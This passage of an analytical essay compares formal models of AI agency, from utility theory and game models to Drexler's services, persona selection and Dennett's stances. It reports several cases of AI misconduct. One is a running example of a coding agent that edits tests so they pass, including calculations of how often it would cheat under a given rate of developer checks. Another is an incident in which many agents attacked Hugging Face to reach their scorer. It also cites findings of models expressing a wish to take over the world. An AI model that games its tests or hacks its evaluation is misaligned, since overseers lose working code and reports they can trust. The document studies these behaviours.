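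The volunteers may still have considered their own interests. Some thought their own tasks were already lost, and one agent abandoned an experiment because the risk to its task seemed too high. Agents that care mostly about their own success and a little about everyone else's could behave like this. Suppose an agent gives each other agent's success 1% of the weight it gives its own, and an experiment would raise the chances of 500 others by one percentage point each. The experiment is then worth 500 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.05 times as much to the agent as its own success, so it should sacrifice its own task only if that task has less than a 5% chance of succeeding.

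The agents might also have formed a group agent, a group with its own goals and ways of making decisions, as a company has. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and METR found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with that agent. Agents passed projects on to successors, and together they achieved things that METR thinks even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. But the group's procedures were weak. One agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and then went ahead.

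METR analysed 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and tagged 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it. It tagged only 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the collective. Most of the agents therefore seem to have had their own reasons to join, although Levine's claim that the goal of hacking the site came from another AI agent, not a human, may be true of the plan.

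The incident looks most like a game among many players whose goals largely overlapped, since this explains both the cooperation and the conflicts. Treating the board as a group agent still helps predict some things, such as that a project would continue after the agent that started it stopped. Causal tests, which examine whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects, might offer a more principled way to choose between these descriptions. Whichever is better, testing each agent alone would not have shown how it behaved after reading messages from hundreds of others.

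### Choosing an equilibrium and the players

A common objection to game models is that many games have several equilibria. In the program game, two FairBots are in equilibrium, but so are two programs that always defect. Predicting only that two coding agents will reach an equilibrium therefore doesn't tell us whether they will do the checks. Wyeth and colleagues say it is unclear why players should learn to play any particular equilibrium. Learning can lead players to one, but which one may depend on their initial beliefs. With the small set of policies described earlier, these beliefs determine whether two agents cooperate for ever or end up defecting for ever.

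Many results also assume that the players know a lot about one another. Kalai and Lehrer's result requires every player to know the game and that the others are Bayesian learners. In the solution with reflective oracles, all the players consult the same oracle, so they start with a shared answer to their circular reasoning about one another. Barasz and colleagues quote the economist Ken Binmore, who compared players that count on rational opponents to a bridge expert who usually loses and blames the other players' mistakes. The learning models partly answer this criticism, because a player need only assume that the others' policies belong to a very large set, which includes foolish policies. But these models need far more computation than any real agent has.

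The modeller also has to decide who counts as a player. Suppose the developer currently checks 10% of jobs. If the modeller treats the developer as part of the environment, editing the tests is worth 0.855 to the agent and repairing the code 0.6, so the model predicts that the agent will always edit. If the modeller treats her as a player, the model predicts that in equilibrium the agent will edit in 20% of jobs. The right choice depends on how quickly the developer changes her checks when the agent's behaviour changes, which the modeller can find out only by studying the developer.

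## Describing the particular system instead of agents in general

Each model of the coding agent so far has needed facts about that agent, such as what it values, what it does by default, or how quickly its developer reacts to a bad edit. Some researchers conclude that they should start from such facts, and ask how developers built and trained a system and what it can access once it is in use.

Levine's outline of how people produce an AI system shows the appeal of this approach. Developers define the behaviour they want, choose a way to measure it, train the system, test it and deploy it. When the system fails, they can trace the failure to one of these stages. Levine gives the example of a tool for proving inequalities. If it proves a weaker statement than the mathematician intended, the developers' definition of the behaviour was incomplete. If it fails when the two sides are equal, such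 cases were probably rare in the training examples.

A coding agent's habit of editing tests could also start at any stage. The developer may have defined the task as making the tests pass, or scored the agent without looking at changes to the test files. The training tasks may have rewarded such changes. The trial runs may have used read-only tests, so nobody saw the habit before release. Each cause needs a different repair. The utility model describes all these agents the same way, as placing a high value on broken code that passes the tests, so it does not help the developer choose a repair.

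### Many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019), an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applied this approach to AI far more capable than today's. He starts from the tasks that AI systems perform for people and calls the systems services, whereas researchers usually picture AI this capable as a single mind with goals. The forum LessWrong defines a service in his sense as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

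In his slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler argues that AI can automate the research and development that produces AI systems, because that work is a collection of tasks. This automation speeds up the improvement of AI. Eventually, services would cover nearly every task, including developing new services. Drexler counts this as general intelligence because when no service exists for a task, other services can build one. No component has to modify itself, exist continuously or pursue goals in the wider world. He thinks people expect these traits in AI because living things have them.

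Drexler accepts the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem but thinks it constrains services very little. A translation service, for example, is a fixed function from one piece of text to another. It cannot violate the theorem's axioms, however much knowledge it draws on, and it need not have goals beyond the current translation.

A system of services may also have no utility function, even if each component has one. Suppose three reviewing services vote on patches X, Y and Z. One ranks them X > Y > Z, another Y > Z > X, and the third Z > X > Y. A majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, so the system's preferences are circular and no utility function can represent them.

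In the services model, the system's behaviour depends on how its components are connected. A developer could replace the coding agent with one service that proposes a repair, another that criticises it, and a third that runs the tests. Only the third would have access to the tests, so making the proposer better at programming would not let it edit them. Drexler adds that a user can question the critic separately from the proposer, which she could not do with a single agent.

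Nobody has tested the services model in a controlled experiment, and the evidence since 2019 is mixed. One general network can now translate, summarise and write code, and companies sell agents that work on a project for hours. Drexler argued that collusion between services is avoidable, because a fixed function cannot negotiate or adapt to another agent's purpose. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could do both over their message board, so the incident shows that designing components to be separate is not enough to prevent collusion. It does not refute Drexler, who expected harmful interactions between services to be routine and called the unintended emergence of agent-like behaviour a real concern. He also described his model as only "mostly descriptive". Even if companies prefer to build general agents, bounded services may be the safer design.

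### Reward as a training signal

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that treating reward as an agent's goal by definition misleads people about trained networks. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, a training program changes the network's parameters θ after an action by

Δθ = αR ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the network gave to action a in state s, R is the reward that followed, and α is a step size. The gradient ∇ log π is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. The reward only sets how far the parameters move. The network need not observe the reward or represent it, so Turner asks what tendencies the updates have strengthened. Drexler had made a related point in 2019. The reinforcement learning algorithm itself takes no actions, and the trained agent it produces learns nothing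 by acting.

Suppose the coding agent gets a reward of 1 whenever the tests pass, but at first edits the tests in only one task in a million. If that rate stays the same, there is a 99% chance it will edit no tests in 10,000 training tasks. In that case, no update will have strengthened editing, even though editing would have earned the reward more often than repairing the code. A reward maximiser that knew this would edit the tests at the first opportunity.

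Turner's argument does not rule out that a trained agent might come to pursue reward. If the agent tries editing during training, the updates will quickly make editing more common. A network that understands how people score its work might also learn to aim at the score, because this aim succeeds on every training task. The agents in the Hugging Face attack took an interest in their scorer, which suggests that something like this can happen.

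Langosco and colleagues (2022) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can learn a different goal from the one its reward function describes. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles. The agents earned reward by reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. In another game, agents earned reward by opening chests with keys. They trained on levels with more chests than keys. When tested on levels with more keys than chests, they kept collecting keys they could not use.

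During training, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, so the reward didn't determine which one the agents learned. The researchers also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. The larger the share of these levels, the less often the agents ran past the coin. A developer could vary a coding agent's training tasks in the same way. If the tests are accurate and read-only in every task, "make the tests pass" and "make the code work" earn the same reward. The developer could include some tasks with writable or faulty tests and reward the agent only when hidden checks confirm that the code works.

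A researcher who assumed that the CoinRun agents' utility function was the reward function would have predicted the wrong behaviour, although one could describe the agents afterwards as maximising a utility function that favours the right-hand wall. The agents were small networks trained from scratch on simple games, so we cannot infer from the results which goal a large language model will learn. It is also debatable whether running right was a goal or just a habit.

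### Characters that a language model plays

Large language models first learn to predict text, much of which records what people and fictional characters say and do. In the essay *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus proposed treating such a model as a simulator and the characters in its text as what it simulates. In this view, the simulator doesn't share the characters' goals, just as the laws of physics don't share the goals of the people who obey them.

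*Role play with large language models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) similarly describes a chatbot as playing a part, and illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A person who has thought of an object is committed to it, but a language model may not be. If the user asks it to reveal the object and regenerates the reply several times, it may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers. A formal model that gives the chatbot one fixed set of beliefs would not predict this. For the same reason, a developer who asks a coding agent why it edited the tests should regenerate the answer a few times before believing it.

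After this first stage, developers train a commercial assistant further. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that this later training mostly selects and refines one of the characters the network can already simulate, which they call the Assistant. All three work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They suggest asking, for each training example, what sort of character would respond that way. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character in other respects too.

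A simplified version uses Bayes' rule. Suppose the network gives a probability of 98% to the Assistant being a conscientious engineer and 2% to its being a cheat. Training then rewards an edit to the tests that nobody asked for. A conscientious engineer would make such an edit 1% of the time and a cheat 50% of the time, so the probability of a cheat rises to

(0.02 × 0.5) ÷ (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.51

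If the prompt had asked for the edit, both characters might have made it 90% of the time, so the probability of a cheat would have stayed at 2%. These numbers are invented, and Marks and colleagues think that treating all later training as Bayesian updating is probably too strong. Still, their persona account predicts that a cheat will also misbehave in unrelated conversations, while a utility function fitted to the agent's choices about tests implies nothing about its behaviour there.

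### Evidence for the persona account

Experiments have found this kind of spillover. Marks and colleagues cite work by Betley and others in which language models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, training on the same code did not make the models broadly misaligned. Training a model to use archaic names for birds can likewise lead it to write that the United States has 38 states, as someone in the nineteenth century might.

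Studies of the networks' internals also support the account. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, that strongly controlled this broad misalignment. Strengthening the pattern increased the bad behaviour, and suppressing it had the opposite effect. The pattern was also active when the network read quotations from morally questionable characters. Anthropic calls patterns that control character traits "persona vectors". Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern associated with being an assistant, and it was already present in networks that had only learned to predict text.

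Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Marks and colleagues use the account to explain several results that other researchers had already found, which is weaker support than predicting new ones. They also warn that patterns left over from the first stage of training may be easier to interpret than new patterns, which would make the reuse of old patterns look more common than it is. A study by Tice and colleagues is closer to a direct test. They added more descriptions of badly behaved AI to the text a network first learned from, and the finished assistant behaved worse. Adding descriptions of well-behaved AI improved its behaviour.

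### Whether the character explains everything

If the Assistant's traits determined everything an AI assistant did, developers would only have to make those traits good. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the traits do determine everything, and describe a range of views. At one extreme, the network is a neutral simulation engine and all goals belong to the characters it simulates. At the other, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant only as long as this serves them.

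Marks and colleagues also describe a possibility in between, in which training produces a simple mechanism for switching between characters. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer most questions well but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever someone mentions the Olympics. In the second case, the network misleads the user even though neither character lies. A coding network rewarded for passing tests could similarly switch to an engineer who sincerely believes that the tests are out of date. The developer would find nothing wrong by examining that engineer's honesty, and would have to study when the switch happens.

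Two experiments on Claude bear on these views. In one, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual formatting of a conversation. It continued the text as if the request were part of a data file, and showed no sign of pursuing an aim outside its role as the Assistant. In the other, a user promised to flip a coin to decide between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes and a harmful one that it dislikes. When the network predicted how the user's message would continue, it gave the outcome leading to the preferred task a probability of 88% and the other outcome 1%. Over many versions of this experiment, the network typically gave each outcome about 50% before its later training. After that training, the Assistant's preferences affected the network's predictions of what the user would write.

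This is evidence against the view that the finished network is purely a predictor. It does not show whether the network has acquired its own goals or the Assistant's traits have leaked into its other predictions, and Marks and colleagues do not think their observations settle the question.

### Norms suited to a role

These accounts describe how a system behaves, but a developer also needs a standard for how it should behave. The usual standard is to maximise the satisfaction of people's preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject this standard because they think expected utility theory describes people poorly and that rationality doesn't require AI to follow it.

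AI researchers who infer people's preferences from their choices often assume that the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(βU), the formula Ortega and colleagues derived for an agent with limited computation and a uniform default policy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people make systematic mistakes, such as misjudging small probabilities, rather than random ones. The same choices can also fit very different utility functions. A shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges may prefer apples, but a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else fits equally well.

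Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people work out their preferences from reasons and values, and sometimes cannot rank two options at all. For example, someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and material security in a country without political freedom may be unable to rank them. They therefore propose modelling a decision in three steps: the person evaluates the options by each of her values, weighs the values against one another as far as she can, and then decides. A coding agent that modelled its user this way would record speed and readability separately, without assuming how much of one the user would trade for the other.

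They argue that expected utility is neither necessary nor sufficient as a standard for AI. An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid exploitation if it never accepts an option worse than one it has already turned down, and many utility functions are too hard to maximise in a reasonable time. The theory also does not specify which preferences are acceptable, so a coding agent that always prefers cheating to honest work can satisfy all four axioms.

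They also worry about what a utility maximiser would do across many tasks. Suppose a coding agent receives a reward R(s, c) that depends on the state s and the user's instructions c, and cares about the total

U = Σₜ R(sₜ, cₜ)

If a hard repair succeeds 60% of the time and a trivial change always succeeds, the agent gains 0.4 by persuading the user to ask for the trivial change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the agent have preferences only between outcomes that follow from the same instructions. It would then try to do each job well without trying to influence which job it gets. They admit it is unclear how to train such preferences at scale.

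More broadly, they propose aligning an AI system with norms that suit its role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. They think developers partly do this already, because human raters comparing a chatbot's answers usually judge which is more helpful or less harmful rather than simply reporting what they would want for themselves. For a general assistant, they suggest the ideal of a good assistant, who doesn't assume they know what the user wants, leaves hard choices to the user and respects other people's interests.

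A coding agent could follow the norms of a good software engineer. It would not change a test to hide a bug, it would report any test it did change, and it would ask the user if her request conflicted with the tests. These norms would forbid a dishonest edit even if the user would be delighted with a passing test suite, but would allow an edit she had asked for because a test was out of date. Norms can be vague, though, and people disagree about them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave the content of the norms for society to decide. We also can't use a norm to predict what an agent will do. The persona account suggests that training on norms might work because an agent that learned to report its edits honestly could become more honest in general.

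### How long a particular description lasts

A description of one system can go out of date quickly. In 2024, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote that most existing AI systems were best thought of as tools, which could not seek control over their environment because they could not represent it. Two years later, the agents in the Hugging Face attack were investigating their own evaluation. A general model also needs updating, because the utilities and probabilities a developer puts into it may change with every new version. But theorems about utility maximisers remain true after such a change, while last year's training records may no longer apply to the product.

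Heavier reinforcement learning particularly threatens the persona account because it can produce goal-directed behaviour that has nothing to do with human characters. Networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level with no human examples to imitate. Marks and colleagues expect that much more of this training would give networks more opportunity to develop goals outside any persona. But they argue that a network which can already simulate purposeful people will probably adapt that ability before it learns a new one, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. They also had the impression that the account did not become less useful in 2025, when developers greatly expanded this training, but they favour the account and did not measure its usefulness. Levine thinks describing AI agents by their goals is increasingly useful, and notes that when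 an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do.

Describing an existing system also gives no obvious grounds for claims about systems that nobody has built. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that reasoning from training methods depends on guesses about how developers will build future AI. They suggest reasoning from economics or evolution instead, by asking which systems will sell or spread. They cite Drexler on the idea that economic incentives may favour services over agents, and Hendrycks on whether evolutionary pressures will lead capable AI to displace human control of the economy. These predictions cover systems whose design is unknown, but they are too broad to show whether a particular coding agent will edit its tests.

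A claim about a training method can also apply to future systems, as long as developers still use the method. For example, if two goals earn the same reward in every training task, the reward alone cannot determine which one the system learns. This was true of the small networks that played CoinRun, and it will be true of any later coding agent trained in the same way. But this is a general claim about learning systems, so researchers who start from particular systems still need some general theory to say anything about the next one.

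## Treating agency as a way of describing a system

A developer can describe her coding agent as a network that turns text into text, or as something that wants the tests to pass. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that attributing beliefs and goals to a system is a strategy for predicting its behaviour. On this view, she should model the system as an agent whenever doing so gives better predictions, or takes less work, than the alternatives.

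### Dennett's three stances

Dennett introduced the idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971). He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do:

- the physical stance: predict from the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics, as one would for a rock sliding down a slope;
- the design stance: ignore the physics and assume that the thing will work as its designers intended;
- the intentional stance: treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly.

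His example was a computer that plays chess. An engineer could in principle predict its next move from the currents in its chips, or by tracing through its program. An opponent who knows nothing about either can assume that the computer wants to win and predict that it will play its best move. This takes far less work and is usually accurate if the program plays well. But this method won't predict a crash, and the engineer has to go back to the program or the chips to explain one.

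According to Stephen Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), Dennett counts any object as an "intentional system" if people can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming it will behave rationally. Even a thermostat can qualify, whether or not it really has beliefs.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter rule, the unity condition. We should explain behaviour by beliefs and goals only if they unify cases that no single mechanism covers. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to different sights and smells, and probably no one chemical process explains all of these cases and nothing else. One switch explains everything a thermostat does. If a coding agent always deletes the failing test with the same command, that habit alone explains its behaviour. But if it deletes a test in one project, loosens a threshold in another and hard-codes the expected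 answer in a third, the goal of passing tests unifies these cases.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice of stance into a calculation. They compare two kinds of description. A device is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An agent is a goal, together with the assumption that the system mostly chooses the best action for that goal. An observer who starts out thinking the two equally likely can apply Bayes' rule to the system's behaviour:

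P(agent | behaviour) = M_g ÷ (M_g + M_d)

Here M_g is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the goals the observer considers, and M_d is the same average over devices.

A falling stone is better described as a device than as an agent, because saying that it wants to reach the ground leaves its parabolic path unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. The go program AlphaGo contains a network that plays well even without searching ahead. Describing that network as a device takes a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at go" is short. The network therefore counts as an agent even though it only reacts to the board, which makes this an as-if model of agency.

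The researchers tried the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices they considered choose each move based on the previous move and whatever is in front of them. The agents head for one of the balloons but occasionally make mistakes. The table gives the surprise, −log P, of each path when the triangle is described as a device and as an agent. A lower value means the description predicts the path better.

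| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Following the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Slow route to a balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the straight path, the difference of about 6.9 gives odds of roughly 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The slow route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but the agent description was still more probable because the balloon was hard to reach by simple reactions.

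The same calculation shows why varied circumstances matter for the coding agent. Suppose it has four possible actions, and in each of five jobs it picks the one that best serves passing the tests. The developer considers four goals equally likely and assumes an agent picks the best action 90% of the time. The goal of passing tests alone contributes ¼ × 0.9⁵, or 0.148, to M_g. If each job presented a new obstacle, a device with no rule for these situations would be equally likely to take any of the four actions, so M_d is (¼)⁵, or 0.001. The probability that the system is an agent is about 99%. If all five jobs presented the same obstacle, a device could have a fixed response to it. The researchers' formula gives M_d as 0.018 in that case, and the probability that the system is an agent falls to 89%.

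The answer also depends on which descriptions the observer considers. One triangle moved towards one balloon and then turned towards another. The surprise of its movement was 64.5 when it was described as a device, 92.1 as an agent with one fixed goal, and 30.3 as an agent that could change its goal. An observer who considered only the first two descriptions would have called it a device.

Considering every possible program doesn't remove this problem. If the observer weights programs by length, as AIXI does, a device can be a program that contains a planner and a goal. The device description is then longer than the agent description by at most the length of the planner, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for their computing time. But agents aren't penalised for the time they spend planning, so almost everything might look like an agent.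 To compensate, Orseau and colleagues propose a heavier penalty on complicated goals. They accept that the resulting probability is subjective and depends on what the observer knows and can compute.

### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two objections to this method. If a system makes only one choice between two options, its behaviour is so simple that no goal could describe it more briefly. The method also considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfectly suited to stopping the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. The paper therefore defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently.

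They make this precise with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of causes and effects. Square nodes represent an agent's decisions, diamonds represent its utility and circles represent everything else. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it chooses, and every other arrow shows a causal influence.

In a diagram of the coding agent, one arrow runs from its action to working code and another from working code to passing tests. A third runs directly from the action to passing tests, because the agent can edit the tests. An agent has a reason to influence a variable only if it lies on a path of arrows from the agent's action to its utility. If the utility is passing tests, working code lies on such a path, so the agent may write working code as a means to passing them. If the utility is working code, passing tests are not on any path to it, so the agent has no reason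 to tamper with the tests.

Modellers usually assume which node is the decision and which is the utility. Kenton and colleagues show how to identify these nodes by experiment. In their example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The ground is icy, so the mouse ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse tries to go right, it therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it tries to go left, the probability is 0.3.

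If the researchers usually put the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, it starts going left. It also changes direction if they make the ice so slippery that it usually ends up on the wrong side. The mouse's choice is a decision because it responds to these changes, and would stop responding if the choice had no effects. To find out what the mouse wants, the researchers can give it cheese wherever it ends up. The mouse then has no reason to respond to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese.

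### The thermostat and the coding agent

A thermostat fails this test, because it does not adapt when someone replaces the heater with a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way. The finished policy is fixed and generally would not adapt to a changed environment, but retraining there would produce a different policy. In their view, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

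A coding agent's network is usually fixed too, but the agent can read, so a developer can tell it that its actions now have different effects. Suppose the agent has been editing the tests. The developer sets up a program that restores the original tests before every run, and tells the agent about it. If the agent was editing the tests to make them pass, it should now ask the user, which leads to a pass with probability 0.8. If it keeps editing, either the editing was a habit or the agent has not understood the change.

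She can distinguish an agent that wants only a passing test log from one that wants working code by making the log report a pass whatever happens, then telling the agent that the user has no idea how the program should behave. Asking the user is now less likely to produce working code than a repair is, so an agent that wants working code should switch from asking to repairing, while one that wants only a passing test log has no reason to change its behavior.

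These experiments can correct mistakes in a safety analysis. Everitt and colleagues had proposed that a content recommender should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would gain nothing by changing those opinions. Their diagram seemed to confirm this, but it describes both a safe and an unsafe version of the system. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers would commonly fit such a model to the behaviour of past users. If people started reacting differently to recommendations, the model's predictions would change, and so would the system's policy. The system would then be adapting to how it influences people, which the proposal was meant to prevent.

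Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct diagram if, among other conditions, every agent chooses optimally after every change, which real coding agents don't do. The procedure also identifies an agent by its utility, so in an assistance game, where the human and the assistant share a utility, it merges them into one agent. For the same reason, it would not settle whether the agents that attacked Hugging Face were one agent or many, at least where they shared a goal.

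### Whether agency depends on a frame of reference

In the mouse experiment, someone has to choose which variables to include. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every measurement of agency depends on choices like this, which together form a frame of reference. They take four properties of an agent from earlier work in philosophy and biology and argue that each depends on the frame.

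An agent needs a boundary between it and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we can treat as part of the person or as part of the world. We have the same choice with the coding agent's notes file. The example shows only that we must say which system we are asking about. Two people who draw different boundaries are asking about different systems, so their answers need not conflict. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that their argument does not depend on the boundary alone.

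An agent must also be the source of its actions. A bird flapping its wings meets this condition, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball does not. For this condition they rely on Kenton and colleagues, who give the example of a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer. If the modeller's diagram includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the accuracy of its readings, the blueprint is a decision and accuracy is the utility. If she leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If she leaves out accuracy instead, the thermometer becomes the utility. Kenton and colleagues see no contradiction, because the shorter diagrams are coarser descriptions of the same process. Once the modeller has chosen the variables, the result depends on how the designer would really respond.

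Abel and colleagues' argument is strongest for the third property, having a goal. One can describe a rock as wanting to roll downhill, or even as wanting to convince everyone that it is a rock. A reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. An observer therefore needs some principle, such as a preference for simple goals, to decide which goals are meaningful. Abel and colleagues call the choice of principle arbitrary, but they show only that the observer has to choose one. Some principles may predict new behaviour much better than others. In the grid, allowing the triangle to change its goal cut its surprise from 92.1 to 30.3, which is a good reason to prefer that frame.

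The last property is adaptivity. Whether a fixed policy that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive depends on whether any change in output counts as adaptation, or only a change in the policy. Adaptivity is therefore partly a matter of definition, but once we define adaptation as Kenton and colleagues do, whether a thermostat adapts to a new cooler is a question of fact.

Abel and colleagues conclude that agency depends on the frame because it requires all four properties. They acknowledge that they have not defined frames mathematically or proved the claim. An observer does have to make these choices before measuring agency, but the answer doesn't necessarily change with the frame. A system might lack at least one of the properties in every frame, or have all four in every frame that anyone would find useful. Some frames may also be better than others. Physicists have rules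 for converting a train's speed from one frame of reference to another, but Abel and colleagues offer no such rules for agency. They also leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest that Dennett's approach could be developed into a rule for choosing the one that predicts or explains best.

### Why a useful description works

Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views of what it is to have a belief. Realists think having a particular belief is like having a virus, an internal fact about which observers can only make educated guesses. Interpretationists think it is more like having style or talent.

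Dennett thought that the patterns we describe with beliefs and desires are real. In a passage that Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes, he compares an Earthling who predicts people's behavior from their intentions with a Martian who charts the physical course of events. To a Martian without the intentional stance, the Earthling's success would look like a miracle. Dennett argues that the Earthling succeeds because the patterns persist despite physical disturbances that are effectively random. For example, someone who intends to be home for dinner will probably take the bus if her train is cancelled.

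A realist can accept this and still ask why the pattern persists. Treating the thermostat as an agent works in an ordinary house because somebody connected it to a heater, and anyone who knows this also knows when the description will fail. Suppose two coding agents edited tests equally often last month, one because it had learned to pass tests by any available means, and the other because it had copied the habit of deleting tests from examples in a few old projects. "It wants the tests to pass" fits both records, but if the developer makes the test files read-only, only the first agent is likely to look for another way to pass them. To predict this, the developer needs to know why the description worked, or to run the experiment.

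The realist's explanation need not involve anything like a stored belief or goal. For the thermostat, the explanation is a wire and an engineer's intentions. Some researchers have tried to prove that sufficiently adaptable systems must contain world-models. Such a proof would strengthen the realist's case about capable AI.

### Using several models at once

If a model of agency is a tool for prediction, a researcher can use more than one. Bales recommends this for artificial general intelligence. He thinks researchers need not choose between formal models and studying what goals such systems are likely to have. He would use expected utility theory alongside informal ideas about goals, game theory for interactions among AI systems, people and institutions, and predictive processing, the approach in cognitive science to which active inference belongs. Each model would provide some evidence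 about what to expect, but he warns that even together they may mislead and would leave a great deal uncertain.

Different sciences already work this way. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, describes a slime mould, a single-celled organism that can find the shortest path through a maze to food. Control theorists can model it as a network of feedback loops, and computer scientists can model it as an algorithm that searches many paths at once. Developmental biologists treat its parts as small agents that coordinate. Cognitive scientists would probably deny that it is an agent. According to Hallgren, the feedback model predicts well in stable surroundings, and the biologists' model does better when the organism meets a new challenge.

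Bales does not say how to weigh the models' predictions when they disagree about the same case. One example is the coding agent whose goal is passing tests while the user is away. With checks fixed at 10% of jobs, the utility model predicts that the agent always edits the tests, while the game model predicts that it edits them in 20% of jobs. Active inference predicts no editing if the goal distribution gives a passing log a probability of 0.8. Averaging the three predictions would give 40%, which none of the models predicts.

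With an existing agent, the developer can test the models against each other. If she announces that she will check 30% of jobs, a utility maximiser would still edit every time, but at 40% it would stop. An active inference agent would repair the code in both cases. After a few such changes, she would know which model to trust for this agent. But Bales is concerned with systems that nobody has built, which have no record to test the models against.

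For such systems, a researcher might rely on the conclusions the models have in common. This helps only to the extent that the models are independent. Active inference and expected utility theory, for example, will often lead to the same conclusion simply because they share much of their mathematics.

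## Does capability push systems towards maximising utility?

Omohundro and Yudkowsky argue that we should expect capable AI to maximise utility because violating any of the four axioms exposes an agent to a sure loss, and capable systems will avoid such losses. Bales rejects both premises. Researchers have also begun to measure how consistent language models are, and their results seem to conflict.

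### Continuity and tiny risks

Bales finds money-pump arguments in the literature for completeness, transitivity and independence, but none for continuity. Suppose a coding agent prefers finishing today to finishing tomorrow, and prefers either to destroying the user's data. It violates continuity if it would rather finish tomorrow than accept any risk of destroying the data, however small, to finish today.

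Bales adapts an argument by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson to show how nearly one can exploit such an agent. He assumes that some outcome A⁻ is slightly worse than A but still better than B, such as finishing today one minute later. The argument has three steps:

- The agent prefers A⁻ to B, and B to every gamble between A and C.
- By transitivity, it prefers A⁻ to every gamble between A and C.
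- An agent that faces such a gamble will therefore give up the minute to escape it, whether the chance of losing the data is 10%, 0.1% or one in a trillion.

The agent still gives up a full minute even as the risk this removes shrinks towards zero. Bales calls this quasi-exploitation. It is not a money pump, because the agent gets something it wants in return for the minute, whereas the customer who traded pizza slices in a circle got nothing for his money.

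A capable system might have such preferences. Bales imagines an AI that promotes wellbeing and counts suffering in proportion to the number of people suffering. It might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and accept a fixed loss to avoid even the slightest chance of it. A swindler could offer this AI infinite value for £100, but the AI would have to consider whether he was lying and whether the money would do more for its goal elsewhere. If the coding agent always puts the data first, it has a more practical problem. It might never finish a job, because nearly every command carries some tiny risk to the data. Its developer would want to correct that, even though nobody is exploiting the agent.

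One could drop continuity and use mathematical models of choice that do without it, but these constrain behaviour less and so may predict less. Bales also suggests keeping it as a simplifying assumption. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, points out that continuity doesn't restrict choices among a finite collection of options, which makes the assumption fairly harmless in practice. For example, suppose the agent refuses a one-in-a-million risk of losing the data. If finishing today is worth 1 and finishing tomorrow 0, a utility of minus one million for losing the data explains the refusal. A more negative utility would explain refusing a smaller risk.

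### Options an agent cannot compare

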